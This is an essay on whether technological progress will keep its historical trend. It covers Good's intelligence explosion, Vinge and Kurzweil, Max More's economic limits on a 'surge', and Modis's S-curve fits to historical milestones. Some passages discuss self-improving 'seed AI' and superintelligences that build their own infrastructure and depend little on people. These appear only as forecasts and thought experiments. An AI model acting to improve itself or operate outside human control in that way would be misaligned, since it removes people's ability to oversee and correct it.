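# Max More, Theodore Modis, Ramez Naam and Bryan Caplan on whether technological progress will keep to its historical trend

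## What steady progress means, and the prediction it opposes

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which technology begins to change too fast for past experience to guide forecasts. Writers disagree about what would cause it, and some use the word to mean different things. Most versions involve machines more intelligent than people, and the best-known forecasts place it in the first half of the twenty-first century.

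Max More, Theodore Modis, Ramez Naam and Bryan Caplan all doubt that technology is heading for a sudden explosion of progress, but their views differ. More, a philosopher, expects a surge but thinks economic and social limits will keep it from becoming a sudden break. Modis, a physicist and forecaster, expects change to slow down. Naam, a technologist and novelist, expects progress to stay fast but doubts that AI systems will set off a runaway by improving themselves. Caplan, an economist, has stated his views in blog posts and bets, and the long record of economic growth is the natural way to test them. "Steady progress", meaning growth by a constant percentage each year, fits some of these views better than others and does not fit Modis's at all.

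### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the basic argument for the prediction. In a 1959 IBM research lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he reasoned that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He refined the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than any person could, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion, and the term now means a runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems ever faster. He thought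 it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

Good's argument describes a loop in which each machine designs a better one. It does not establish how much better each machine will be or how long each design will take, and without those two numbers nobody can tell whether the loop produces an intelligence explosion. Researchers now call the loop alone recursive self-improvement. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term even where humans still do almost all of the work, or where the gains quickly fizzle out. A sceptic can therefore accept recursive self-improvement in this sense and still reject the explosion.

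Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction writer, attached the word "Singularity" to the idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depended on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates for this break with past progress largely on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades.

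Vinge used an analogy with evolution to argue that greater intelligence would speed up progress. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. He thought that minds that ran such trials much faster still would differ from people as people differ from animals, and that part of their progress would be creating even more intelligent minds in even less time. He could imagine the decisive change happening within a month or two, or even a day or two. Later writers call an intelligence explosion that takes days to months a hard takeoff.

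Vinge also described what the world would look like if he were wrong. Engineers would fail to automate increasingly complex chip design, the hardware curves would begin to level off early in the 2000s, and nobody would be able to improve the very powerful machines that existed by then. He thought people would probably see this as both a golden age and the end of progress.

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people, More among them, to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, as Hanson (1998) records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In his replies, Vinge said he started from the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for another few years, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than past advances. He agreed that nothing in his version had to become infinite. This makes his core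 claim harder to test against data than it first appears, since a growth curve cannot show whether people will understand the progress it measures.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, did rely on growth curves. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolution, biological or technological, uses the methods developed at one stage to create the next, so its pace rises exponentially. He did not expect any single technology to grow forever. Each starts slowly, grows rapidly and levels off as its method runs out of potential, and then a new method takes over. By his count, computing was on its fifth method, the integrated circuit, having started with the calculating machines of the 1890 US Census. He expected the fifth to run out by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace it. A critic of Kurzweil therefore has to show that new methods will stop coming, or will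 arrive too slowly to keep overall growth on its course, and not only that one technology has limits.

Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. On that basis he expected a century's worth of progress, at the 2001 rate, in 25 years, and about 20,000 years' worth in the twenty-first century. His figures match a sum that credits each decade with the speed reached at its end. Ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times make 100 years of progress (20 + 40 + 40), and ten full decades make 20,460. If the speed rises smoothly, the same doubling yields about 67 years of progress in the first 25 and about 14,800 in the century. The choice of method matters less than the unit, because nobody has a way to measure "years of progress".

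Kurzweil defines the Singularity as the nearly vertical part of this curve, where growth is finite but seems infinite to people as they are now. He expects people to keep up by merging with their machines. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly predicted that by 2029 an AI will do everything a human can, and that the Singularity will come in 2045.

These are different predictions, and the differences affect what counts as evidence. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, reports finding nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. The three main groups are intelligence explosion (Good), a horizon beyond which prediction fails (Vinge) and accelerating change (Kurzweil). Another of the nine is that progress reaches infinity in finite time, which Sandberg says few people,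 if any, find plausible.

### Three growth curves

A quantity x grows exponentially when it grows in proportion to its own size, so that x′ = rx, where x′ is the increase per unit of time and r is a fixed rate. The solution is x(t) = x₀e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is constant. For a quantity that grows by a fraction g each year, it is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which gives 35 years at 2% a year, about 23 at 3% and about 2.6 at 30%. Over a century, 2% growth multiplies the starting value by 7, 3% by 19, and 30% by about 250 billion. Growth of world output above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate, is called explosive growth, and it can still be exponential growth at a constant rate.

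In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity rises. The simplest case is x′ = kx², with the solution x(t) = C/(T − t), where k and C are constants and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Each doubling takes half the time remaining until T, so the doublings come faster and faster, and infinitely many occur before T.

Logistic growth begins like exponential growth but levels off at a ceiling K. It follows the equation x′ = rx(1 − x/K), whose solution is x(t) = K/(1 + Ae^(−rt)), where A depends on the starting value. While x is much smaller than K, the factor (1 − x/K) is close to 1 and has little effect. Growth in absolute terms is fastest when x reaches half of K, then slows until the curve is flat. The curve is called an S-curve because of its shape.

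A numerical example shows how little we can learn from the early data. Suppose three quantities all start at 1 and initially grow at 3% a year, compounded continuously, and the logistic one has a ceiling of 10.

| Years elapsed | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.78 | 1.82 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 2.32 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 7.57 | 20.1 | none (infinite at year 33) |

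After five years the three curves differ by less than 2%, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide, because all three begin as 1 + 0.03t and differ only in the terms with t² and higher powers. The logistic and exponential curves remain close for three decades. Anyone who fits a curve to such a record has to get the ceiling, or the absence of one, from another source.

Good's loop can produce any of these paths. If each machine is twice as capable as the one before and every design takes two years, capability grows exponentially. If each machine still doubles capability but the design time halves with each generation, from two years to one year to six months and so on, the whole infinite series takes four years, and growth is hyperbolic. If the design time stays fixed but the gains shrink, from 100% to 50% to 25% and so on, capability levels off at a little under five times its starting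 value.

Kurzweil's own equations produce growth between exponential and hyperbolic. He starts with computing power per dollar that depends on knowledge, and growth of knowledge that depends on computing power, which together give plain exponential growth. He then adds spending on computers, which grows exponentially by itself, so the percentage growth rate of knowledge keeps rising. Kurzweil simplifies the result to the form e^(Ct²), although the equation as he states it gives faster growth, with an exponent that itself grows exponentially. Neither form reaches infinity in finite time. Sandberg asks why spending should grow independently of knowledge, since a more knowledgeable economy could presumably afford more computers. He concludes that the equations do reach infinity in finite time if they include this feedback, but that the result depends on how strong the feedback is. In models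 that Sandberg takes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, growth stays finite if it speeds up only with the logarithm of knowledge, but not if it speeds up with the square of that logarithm.

The computer scientist Ed Felten knows of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal infinity, and he writes in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano objected in a comment under the post that population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, at 0.1% and at 1%. Population history supports both men. Several researchers judged that a hyperbola fitted world population well, so faster-than-exponential growth can evidently last a long time, but Sandberg notes that the numbers have departed from the curve since 1970. He takes the infinity in such a formula as a sign that something outside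 the model will take over before the predicted date, which leaves open how high the curve will climb first.

### What "progress" measures

On a mailing list during the 1998 discussion, Hanson asked what measure of progress Vinge had in mind. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up as the processors that drive it get faster, and he saw immediate problems with this if progress meant the growth of world product. The question applies to everyone in this dispute, because writers use "progress" for at least four quantities: output per head, the price or performance of one technology, the frequency of historical milestones, and the capability of AI systems.

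Output per head is the value of everything an economy produces, divided by its population. If world output grows by 3% a year and population by 1%, output per head grows by about 2%. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson describes a graph by the economic historian Angus Maddison that shows relatively steady growth in world output from 1950 to 2003. He attributes changes of pace to two opposing forces. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, while a larger economy can explore more innovations, which speeds it up. On this account, steady growth depends on a balance between these forces that can shift.

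During much of the same half-century, the price of computation fell at an increasing rate. Kurzweil finds that computer speed per dollar doubled every two years between 1950 and 1966 and every year by about 2000. The two records are compatible because a technology adds to total output roughly in proportion to its share of spending. If computing makes up 2% of an economy and becomes 50% more productive in a year, it adds about one percentage point to growth. If people then spend a smaller share of their income on it, later improvements add less.

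A technology can also change beyond recognition without its growth rate increasing. Felten takes Moore's Law, the rule of thumb about the growth of computing capacity, to mean a doubling every 18 months, or growth of about 60% a year. At that constant rate, capacity doubles 33 times in fifty years, a roughly ten-billion-fold increase. A forecast of steady exponential growth in computing is therefore a forecast of enormous change without a break in the trend.

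Cheap computing is not enough to produce capable AI. Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity from 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. His model predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023. He called such hardware necessary but not sufficient, since intelligence also requires the right software. The price trend alone can't be used to predict when that software will exist.

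The frequency of milestones is the number of major turning points in a given stretch of time. Kurzweil's doubling per decade is a claim about this frequency, and Modis works from a list of dated turning points in cosmic and human history. Sandberg warns of three biases in such lists: more information survives about recent times, recent events may look more dramatic, and people can easily pick the points that fit their expectations. The first two biases crowd milestones towards the present, so a list could show acceleration even if the underlying rate of change were constant.

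AI capability has no natural unit. Sandberg formalises a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line while human intelligence stays constant. People notice differences near their own level far more readily than differences well below it, so the machines seem to stand still for a long time and then overtake people suddenly. The same series is steady on one scale and explosive on another, so a claim that AI is accelerating means little unless its author names the scale.

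Machines can also become more capable without a matching effect on the world. The economist Noah Smith writes in his newsletter Noahpinion that machines now surpass people at almost every mental task, but that the world remains much the same apart from things like a boom in data centres. This is his impression rather than a measurement, and it does not establish whether the effects are delayed or permanently limited. If they are delayed, output should eventually rise with capability. If economic and social arrangements limit how fast output grows, it could stay close to its old trend however good the machines become.

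## Max More, 1998 to 2002: economic and social limits on the speed of change

Max More set out what might hold the economy back in "Singularity Meets Economy", his contribution to the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea. Vinge replied to each written comment, and the debate then moved to the Extropians email list, a forum for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Hanson records that anyone could join the debate there for two weeks.

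More was a transhumanist too. He looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself, and he had no doubt that people would build human-level AI at some point. But he questioned the assumptions that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically, and that everything would then change within hours, days or at most a few weeks. Vinge replied that most people he talked to instead found human-level AI harder to believe in than the jump beyond it.

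Better machines would take longer to invent if More was right about the jump, but if he was right only about the world's response, they could arrive on Vinge's schedule and have their effects later.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

More granted that engineers could easily make a human-level AI think faster, but he argued that a faster mind would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and get slower minds to cooperate. It would also have the same limited imagination and the same trouble with long chains of reasoning. Human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and can speed up research by dividing the work, yet they had not created anything smarter. More concluded that large gains would need better ideas about intelligence and might take years, decades or even centuries.

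The comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker than it looks, because they cannot edit a brain's design, while an AI might be able to rewrite its own program. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, called More's doubt the best objection anyone had raised and answered it along these lines. He imagined a "seed AI", a program designed to improve its own code. It would combine human-like understanding with the speed of ordinary software, so by the time it matched people in general ability, it would already be much better than they are at programming. Yudkowsky expected it to get stuck for a while and then shoot past the human level. He accepted that it might stall at that level if it had little computing power to spare and could not write more efficient code than its creators had, but he thought the stall would last ten years at most.

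Hanson (1998) replied the next day that people have been making themselves more intelligent for a long time and that this record should count as evidence. He argued that smarter people are better at making any given improvement, but they make the easy ones first, so the remaining ones are harder. He added that improvement comes from the whole world economy rather than from one creature working on itself, and that most of it consists of many small gains. Hanson agreed that an AI could change some parts of its own design more easily than people can change theirs, but he asked why an isolated machine should find a long run of easy, large gains when nobody else had. Neither man could point to a machine that had improved itself in this way, and they argued instead from human history, in Hanson's case, and from an analysis of a program that did not exist, in Yudkowsky's.

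Vinge suggested that invention could also stall if the best achievable software improved only with the logarithm of hardware power, a possibility he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Hardware that doubled in power every year would then improve software by the same fixed amount each year, since the logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line. Hardware progress could stay exponential while the machines became more useful only slowly.

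Vinge took the Counterpoint seriously as a possibility, though he did not claim it was a true law. In one of the email posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he ranked a failure to manage complex software as the second most likely outcome, after a very hard takeoff. He told More that he would bet on the Counterpoint if people went on building large systems by conventional, deterministic software engineering. If they turned to less predictable methods that were more like biology, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way. Developers train today's leading AI systems on data instead of writing them line by line, which is closer to the biological approach.

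### A surge instead of a Singularity

More wrote that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought the world would change gradually even if a superintelligence appeared suddenly, because to achieve anything it would need money and would have to work with people, companies and other machines. It would speed up the economy a little, but would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. The size of its effect would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. He thought one or a few would make little difference to overall growth. If people became superintelligent by integrating more closely with machines, which he considered the most likely route, the ability could spread quickly and change would be faster.

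Vinge still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He supported this expectation with his earlier argument that minds which run mental trials faster make faster progress. Hanson, who shared More's objection, pointed in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998) to two facts that do not fit a simple link between the speed of thought and economic growth. Growth had risen greatly over the previous hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although human brains had not become faster. Over the last century computers had become far faster, but growth had barely risen. Hal Finney, another participant, replied that computers might have to pass some threshold of power before they made a difference, and that perhaps they had not yet reached it. This is possible, so the slow growth of the 1990s cannot settle the question.

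More developed his view in a February 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), where he treated the surge as one kind of Singularity instead of an alternative to it. He distinguished it from a "wall" in time beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future, and from a runaway in which AIs leave people behind. In a surge, progress keeps accelerating and rapidly transforms human life, but the rate of change need not come near infinity. People could pass through the change in stages and at different times. For example, More thought it fairly likely that they would achieve very long lives before superintelligence. He still called the surge a Singularity because it would be brief by historical standards, and because people today might find the result largely or completely incomprehensible.

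The surge is therefore a forecast of faster progress, and More expected it fairly soon. He put the "posthuman Singularity" no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess around the middle of the century. Kurzweil, who expected it in about 2045, pointed out that they might be only five years apart. They differed more in their confidence. Kurzweil derived his date from growth curves, while More said he could not model the forces that might slow progress, and that they might cause a delay of two years or of twenty. His eighty-year range also makes his forecast hard to refute. More was still writing about these forces in 2025, in his essay "Putting Brakes on the Singularity".

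Kurzweil accepted that his equations implied at least a surge. He noted that a small change in their assumptions, such as letting spending on computers rise with knowledge, turns the surge into a wall. Neither version has a term for customers, companies or laws, so choosing between them does not answer More's objection.

More also worried that the idea of a Singularity could attract people who wanted salvation, especially if they believed that it would come on a particular date and that others would bring it about. He called them "Passive Singularitarians". He already saw advocates of radical life extension who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, and who were counting on medicine to cure ageing before they died. Kurzweil also disliked passivity, and added that technology could go badly wrong on the way, so people needed to keep thinking about the ethics. He was less worried about the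 longing for salvation, and suggested that people might have it because it prepares them for the Singularity. When More asked who could have given them such a longing, Kurzweil replied that it had evolved as a useful trait in a species able to extend its own abilities. More's worry about passivity explains why he insisted that progress was likely and not inevitable, though it has no bearing on the speed of progress.

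### Invention and adoption

More found Kurzweil's curves persuasive as an account of how people develop new technologies, at least those that depend mainly on computing, but he doubted that the curves described how quickly people put those technologies to use. In 2002 he was helping businesses deal with change, and most of his examples concern adoption, which means getting enough people to use a technology for its effects to show. The others concern invention, which means getting something to work.

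He mentioned money in 1998 but gave no example of an invention or product that lacked it. A shortage of investment could slow either invention or adoption, since research and factories both cost money. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, treats investment as the main control on growth. People's preference for having things now limits how much they invest in the familiar slow mode, while the world's wealth is the only limit in a possible fast mode. A new technology could bring on the fast mode early if it raised the return on investment enough, so sufficiently productive machines could loosen the limit on investment.

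More's example for production was the fuel cell. Engineers had invented it decades earlier, but it did not seem ready to make a major contribution to the energy supply until 2002. Steel mills, electricity, the telephone and the Internet had also taken decades to have widespread effects. These are delays in adoption, although fuel cells presumably also needed further invention before they were cheap and reliable enough to sell. Kurzweil replied that adoption was speeding up, and showed a chart of how long various technologies took to get from invention to use by a quarter of the US population. He admitted that technologies not based on information improve more slowly, though still exponentially. This helps More's argument, because a superintelligence would have to use such technologies to change the physical world.

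Customers delay adoption too. More blamed many of the dot-com failures on business models that required major changes in people's behaviour. The technology worked, but people didn't change their habits. Kurzweil's only answer to this was his point about faster adoption.

More's best evidence concerned organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades, but the effect on productivity became visible only in the mid-1990s, once companies had reorganised their work around them. He saw the same problem with customer-relationship software. Projects often failed even though the software worked, because companies planned badly and did not change their procedures or employees' incentives to fit it. This, too, is a delay in adoption. Kurzweil answered that organisations that cannot master change will not thrive. He may be right, but rivals need time to displace them, so competition would shorten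 the delay without removing it.

Regulation can slow invention itself. More imagined a patient who dies of nerve degeneration because religious conservatives have stopped stem-cell research. Kurzweil thought a ban on therapeutic cloning, in which researchers make stem cells from cloned embryos, would be ignorant and destructive. But he said the controversy had pushed researchers towards turning one type of cell directly into another, which he expected to be a better method. He compared such obstacles to stones in a stream, with the water flowing around them. He said two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly affected the underlying trends. More agreed that a worldwide halt was unlikely. He was thinking of local, temporary delays that could still kill people, including delays in adopting existing treatments, as when a woman dies in childbirth because her culture refuses her medical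 care.

Programming was More's clearest example of slow invention. Languages and tools had improved only slowly over several decades, and he thought that slower fields would hold back faster ones. Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software developers doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year. Kurzweil said that three or four people could now do in a few months what a dozen or more had needed a year or more to do 25 years earlier. If a few months means three, his example implies a doubling roughly every six or seven years, which fits his estimate.

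By More's figures, processors double in power every year and programmers double their output every six years. Over 25 years, processors would become about 34 million times as powerful, while programmers would produce about 18 times as much. Kurzweil denied that the slow parts of society hold back the fast ones, and noted that people who plough with oxen have not slowed down Intel's chip designers. However, a slow field holds back a fast one only when the fast one depends on it. Intel does not need ploughs to design chips, but More's example meets this condition because anyone who wants to use a faster chip needs software for it.

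### How much a delay slows growth

More's examples show that useful inventions can take decades to affect the economy. They do not show that the economy will keep growing at its historical rate, because a fixed delay postpones improvements without reducing their rate. Suppose people always use the technology of twenty years ago. If technology improves by 5% a year, the technology in use also improves by 5% a year. If that rate rises to 30%, the technology in use will start improving by 30% a year twenty years later.

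A delay affects the growth rate only while it is getting longer or shorter. If the technology now in use was invented when technology was growing at rate r, and the delay lengthens by d years each year, the technology in use grows at r(1 − d). Suppose technology improves by 5% a year and the delay shrinks steadily from twenty years to nothing over twenty years. People then adopt forty years of inventions in twenty years, so the technology in use improves by about 10% a year.

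More expected that people would eventually understand thought, emotion and social processes well enough to stop them from slowing progress, but probably not until shortly before the Singularity. Kurzweil's models might therefore overstate progress in the early stages and understate it in the last ones, as practice caught up with technology. In that case, More's limits would delay the surge and make it steeper.

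Growth could stay near its old rate if the delay between invention and adoption kept getting longer. In the 1998 email debate, Finney imagined ideas leaving laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing ahead and others hanging back. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than anyone could implement. If he is right, faster invention adds little to growth as long as people can only absorb change at their old pace. But the delay would have to grow quickly. If invention sped up from 3% to 30% a year and the technology in use kept improving by 3%, people would fall nine-tenths of a year further behind every year. After twenty years they would have adopted only two years' worth of new inventions.

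This becomes harder to imagine if machines also do the work of firms. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* is a thought experiment in which an algorithm-run investment fund owns a company, and algorithm-run banks lend to companies that sell only to one another. Such an economy could build its own mines, roads and factories. It would have no shoppers to win over and no staff to retrain, so several of More's limits would disappear. Laws could still slow it down while people had the power to enforce them. Vinge had made a similar suggestion in 1998, that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on the people they left behind. He also expected new technology to be so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt it, even where they had invested heavily in the old kind.

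Physical work would still take time. In a hypothetical ten-year project, people might spend seven years planning, negotiating and training, and three building and testing. If machines cut the seven years to almost nothing, the project would take three years and go about 3.3 times as fast. If growth throughout the economy sped up by the same factor, a rate of 3% a year would become about 10%, far above the historical rate but well short of explosive growth. To go further, the machines would have to build and test faster as well. More had allowed for this in 1998, when he wrote that physical changes would take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, arrived before superintelligence. Yudkowsky expected the superintelligence to develop nanotechnology quickly by itself, and he relied on the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler for evidence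 that such fast construction was possible.

Damien Sullivan, another participant in the email debate, doubted that replacing the people inside firms would matter so much. He argued that companies are already superintelligences of a kind, because they design aircraft and software that no single person can fully understand. He thought linking minds directly might transform individual lives but raise economic output only modestly. But he assumes that the new firms would work much like the old ones, only more efficiently, and his argument does not cover the case in which firms can manufacture more workers.

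Hanson considered a version of that case, in which computing power went on growing at its usual rate even after it dominated the economy. He estimated that total problem-solving power might then double every two years, but he was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Doubling every two years means growing about 41% a year, so if world output kept up, its growth would be explosive. Hanson later predicted in IEEE Spectrum that human-level machine intelligence could cause a bigger break in economic growth than the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. He had rejected Vinge's timetable for much the same reasons as More, but like More he still expected growth to speed up.

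## Theodore Modis, 2002 to 2012: an S-curve fitted to the milestones of history

Max More expected change to speed up, though with delays, whereas Theodore Modis expected it to slow down. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis fitted curves to a list of turning points that runs from the Big Bang to the Internet. He concluded that change had been fastest around 1990 and would be slower from then on. He expected the intervals between major turning points to grow from about 40 years to thousands of years, whereas at a constant rate of change they would stay equal.

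### Thirteen lists and 28 milestones

Modis started with 20 turning points that he and some colleagues had brainstormed. An S-curve described them well, but critics objected that he might have chosen events that suited the result. So he looked for other people's lists and kept twelve. Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which squeezes the history of the universe into a single year, supplied 47 events, while the American Museum of Natural History contributed 20 and the Encyclopaedia Britannica 16. The biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer sent a list without dates, which Modis filled in. He then added a thirteenth list of his own, partly because he needed data on the twentieth century. Only Sagan's list covered that century, and its calendar format was too coarse to separate recent events.

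The thirteen lists contain 302 dates. Modis sorted them into time intervals that lengthen going back in time, chosen so that each contained one cluster of dates, and took the peak of each cluster as the date of a "canonical" milestone. This gave him 28 milestones, starting with the Big Bang. The last three are modern physics with the car and the aeroplane (100 years before 2000), DNA with the transistor and nuclear energy (50 years), and the Internet with the human genome (5 years). He considered the choice of intervals obvious after plotting the dates in several ways. However, if each interval is longer than the next by a similar factor and contains one milestone, the gaps between milestones will tend to shrink by a similar factor towards the present.

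To measure change, he needed a number for the complexity that each milestone added to the world. He found no satisfactory definition of complexity, so he made one through the idea of importance:

importance = added complexity × time until the next milestone

Modis reasoned that a milestone is more important if it changes more and if the world then stays as it is for longer. He assumed that all 28 milestones were about equally important, because he had kept only the biggest. If importance is a constant I, the complexity added by milestone i is ΔCᵢ = I/ΔTᵢ, where ΔTᵢ is the number of years until the next milestone.

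Under this definition, the dates alone determine how much complexity each milestone added. Modis dates the milestone that includes the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal life, to 430 million years ago, and the next follows 220 million years later. The milestone that includes DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy is followed by the Internet after 45 years. The formula therefore implies that DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy added almost five million times as much complexity as the Cambrian milestone. Modis does not use a separate measure of complexity, so readers cannot check this result against one.

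Kurzweil raised the related problem that complexity sometimes falls between milestones, as it does after a mass extinction. Modis replied that an extinction makes room for new species, and that by the next milestone the world is more complex than before the extinction. This is plausible for extinctions, but it does not show that the size of the increase depends on the time between milestones.

### Two curves through the same points

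On a calendar scale, the milestones lie billions of years apart at first and then crowd into a sliver at the end. Modis therefore replaced the date with the milestone's number, x, which runs from 1 to 28. He fitted two formulas to the complexity added at each milestone:

- exponential: ΔC = e^(ax + b)
- logistic: ΔC = Ma / [(1 + e^(−a(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(a(x − x₀)))]

Here a and b are constants, M is the total complexity that the universe will ever accumulate, and x₀ is the midpoint. The second formula gives the slope of an S-curve. The slope rises almost exponentially at first, peaks at x₀ and then falls symmetrically.

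Modis compared the fits by chi-square, which adds up the squared distances between the data and the curve after scaling each by the estimated error, so a lower score means a better fit. The exponential scored 28.3 with 25 degrees of freedom (data points minus fitted constants), and the logistic scored 20.2 with 24. He converted the scores into confidence levels of 30% and 70%, which are roughly the chances of a mismatch at least this large if the curve were correct. The logistic fits better, but 30% is not low enough to reject the exponential. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, a later discussion of the method, likewise treats the data as compatible with either the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity.

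Modis dated the fastest change in the history of the universe to 1990, the midpoint of his logistic curve. The midpoint fell at milestone 27.89, which is 89% of the way from milestone 27, in 1950, to milestone 28, in 1995.

Readers can use Modis's published constants to trace the evidence for a slowdown. For the gap between the last two milestones, the exponential curve gives about 29 years and the logistic about 42, while the gap on the list is 45. For the three gaps before that one, the exponential fits at least as well. Much of the logistic curve's advantage where the two forecasts begin to diverge therefore depends on a single interval, and its dates come mostly from Modis's own list. He also had no spread of dates from which to estimate errors for the milestones of the last hundred years, so he assigned them the average error, a choice he called arbitrary.

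The forecasts differ far more than the fits do.

| Future milestone | Years after the previous one, logistic | Years after the previous one, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 38 | 13.4 |
| 2nd | 45 | 6.3 |
| 3rd | 69 | 3.0 |
| 4th | 124 | 1.4 |
| 5th | 245 | 0.7 |
| 10th | 10,800 | 0.015 |

Modis thought common sense also ruled out the exponential. Under it, the gaps between future milestones shrink so quickly that they add up to less than 26 years, so people alive in 2026 would have seen all the change that could ever happen. But the logistic curve also has strange consequences. It puts the fastest 80 years in cosmic history within the lifetime of people born in the 1940s, and since the curve is symmetrical, Modis inferred that the universe has about 15 billion years left. Rejecting the exponential does not establish the logistic, because a constant pace would match the last two gaps on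 the list, 50 and 45 years, about as well as a peak does.

He has kept to his forecast. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, still expects novelty to begin slowing soon.

### Who chooses the milestones

Modis was frank about the weaknesses of his data when a journal asked him to review Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which used the milestones as evidence of acceleration. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) admitted that he had stopped reading around page 150, but he had a lot to say about the opening chapter. Two of the lists were not independent of the others, because Modis had supplied the dates in Boyer's and his own consisted of his guesses. Another came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Most lists covered only part of the period. He complained that Kurzweil had checked none of this and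 had even counted Modis's average of the lists as another independent source.

These faults affect Modis's S-curve as much as Kurzweil's exponential. Modis acknowledged this in the same review, writing that there were too many uncertainties to take the fits seriously. He still believed change would slow down, but now relied more on general arguments about growth.

A second problem is the bias towards recent events that Sandberg warned about. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* describes how this bias could create the whole pattern. Suppose that societies give events from two to four lifetimes ago about as much space in their history books as events from four to eight lifetimes ago, and so on, with each earlier period twice as long. Anyone who took milestones from those books would find the gaps between them halving again and again towards the present, whatever the current year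 was.

Modis raised this objection to his own work in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list of milestones because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either was. He conceded that fading memory alone could explain the exponential pattern, in which case the apparent singularity would have nothing to do with 2045 or any other date.

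Modis answered the objection in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that the most important milestones are likely to be remembered. He added that the six most recent milestones had heavily influenced his forecasts and cover too short a period for people to have forgotten anything comparably important. This reply deals with forgetting better than with exaggeration, because an observer in 2000 might have remembered every major event since the Renaissance and still have overrated those of his own lifetime. It also implies that fifteen billion years of data contribute much less to the forecast than the length of the list suggests.

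### Korotayev's hyperbola

Andrey Korotayev, who builds mathematical models of long-run history, shared the doubts about how the milestones were selected and dated, but changed his mind after comparing two lists. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) compares Modis's milestones, leaving out the Big Bang, with 20 "biospheric revolutions" listed by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Panov had compiled his list without knowing of Modis's work and from entirely different sources. The two lists have little in common for the long period between the Cambrian explosion and modern humans.

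Korotayev divided one by the number of years from each milestone to the next, which gives a rate in milestones per year. He then searched for the hyperbola that best matched the rates. For Modis's milestones he found

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. For Panov's list the constant was about 1.9 and the date was 2027. The formula gives about one milestone per century in 1829 and about one per thousand years in AD 29. Both fits had an R² of 0.999, meaning that the curve accounted for 99.9% of the variation.

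Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling this pattern exponential, but it is exponential when plotted against the number of milestones and hyperbolic when plotted against calendar time. Because the constant is close to 2, each milestone comes about halfway between the previous one and 2029, so each gap is about half as long as the one before it. In Modis's exponential fit, each gap is a bit less than half as long as the one before it. Korotayev's curve is therefore close to the one Modis rejected, but it reaches infinity later.

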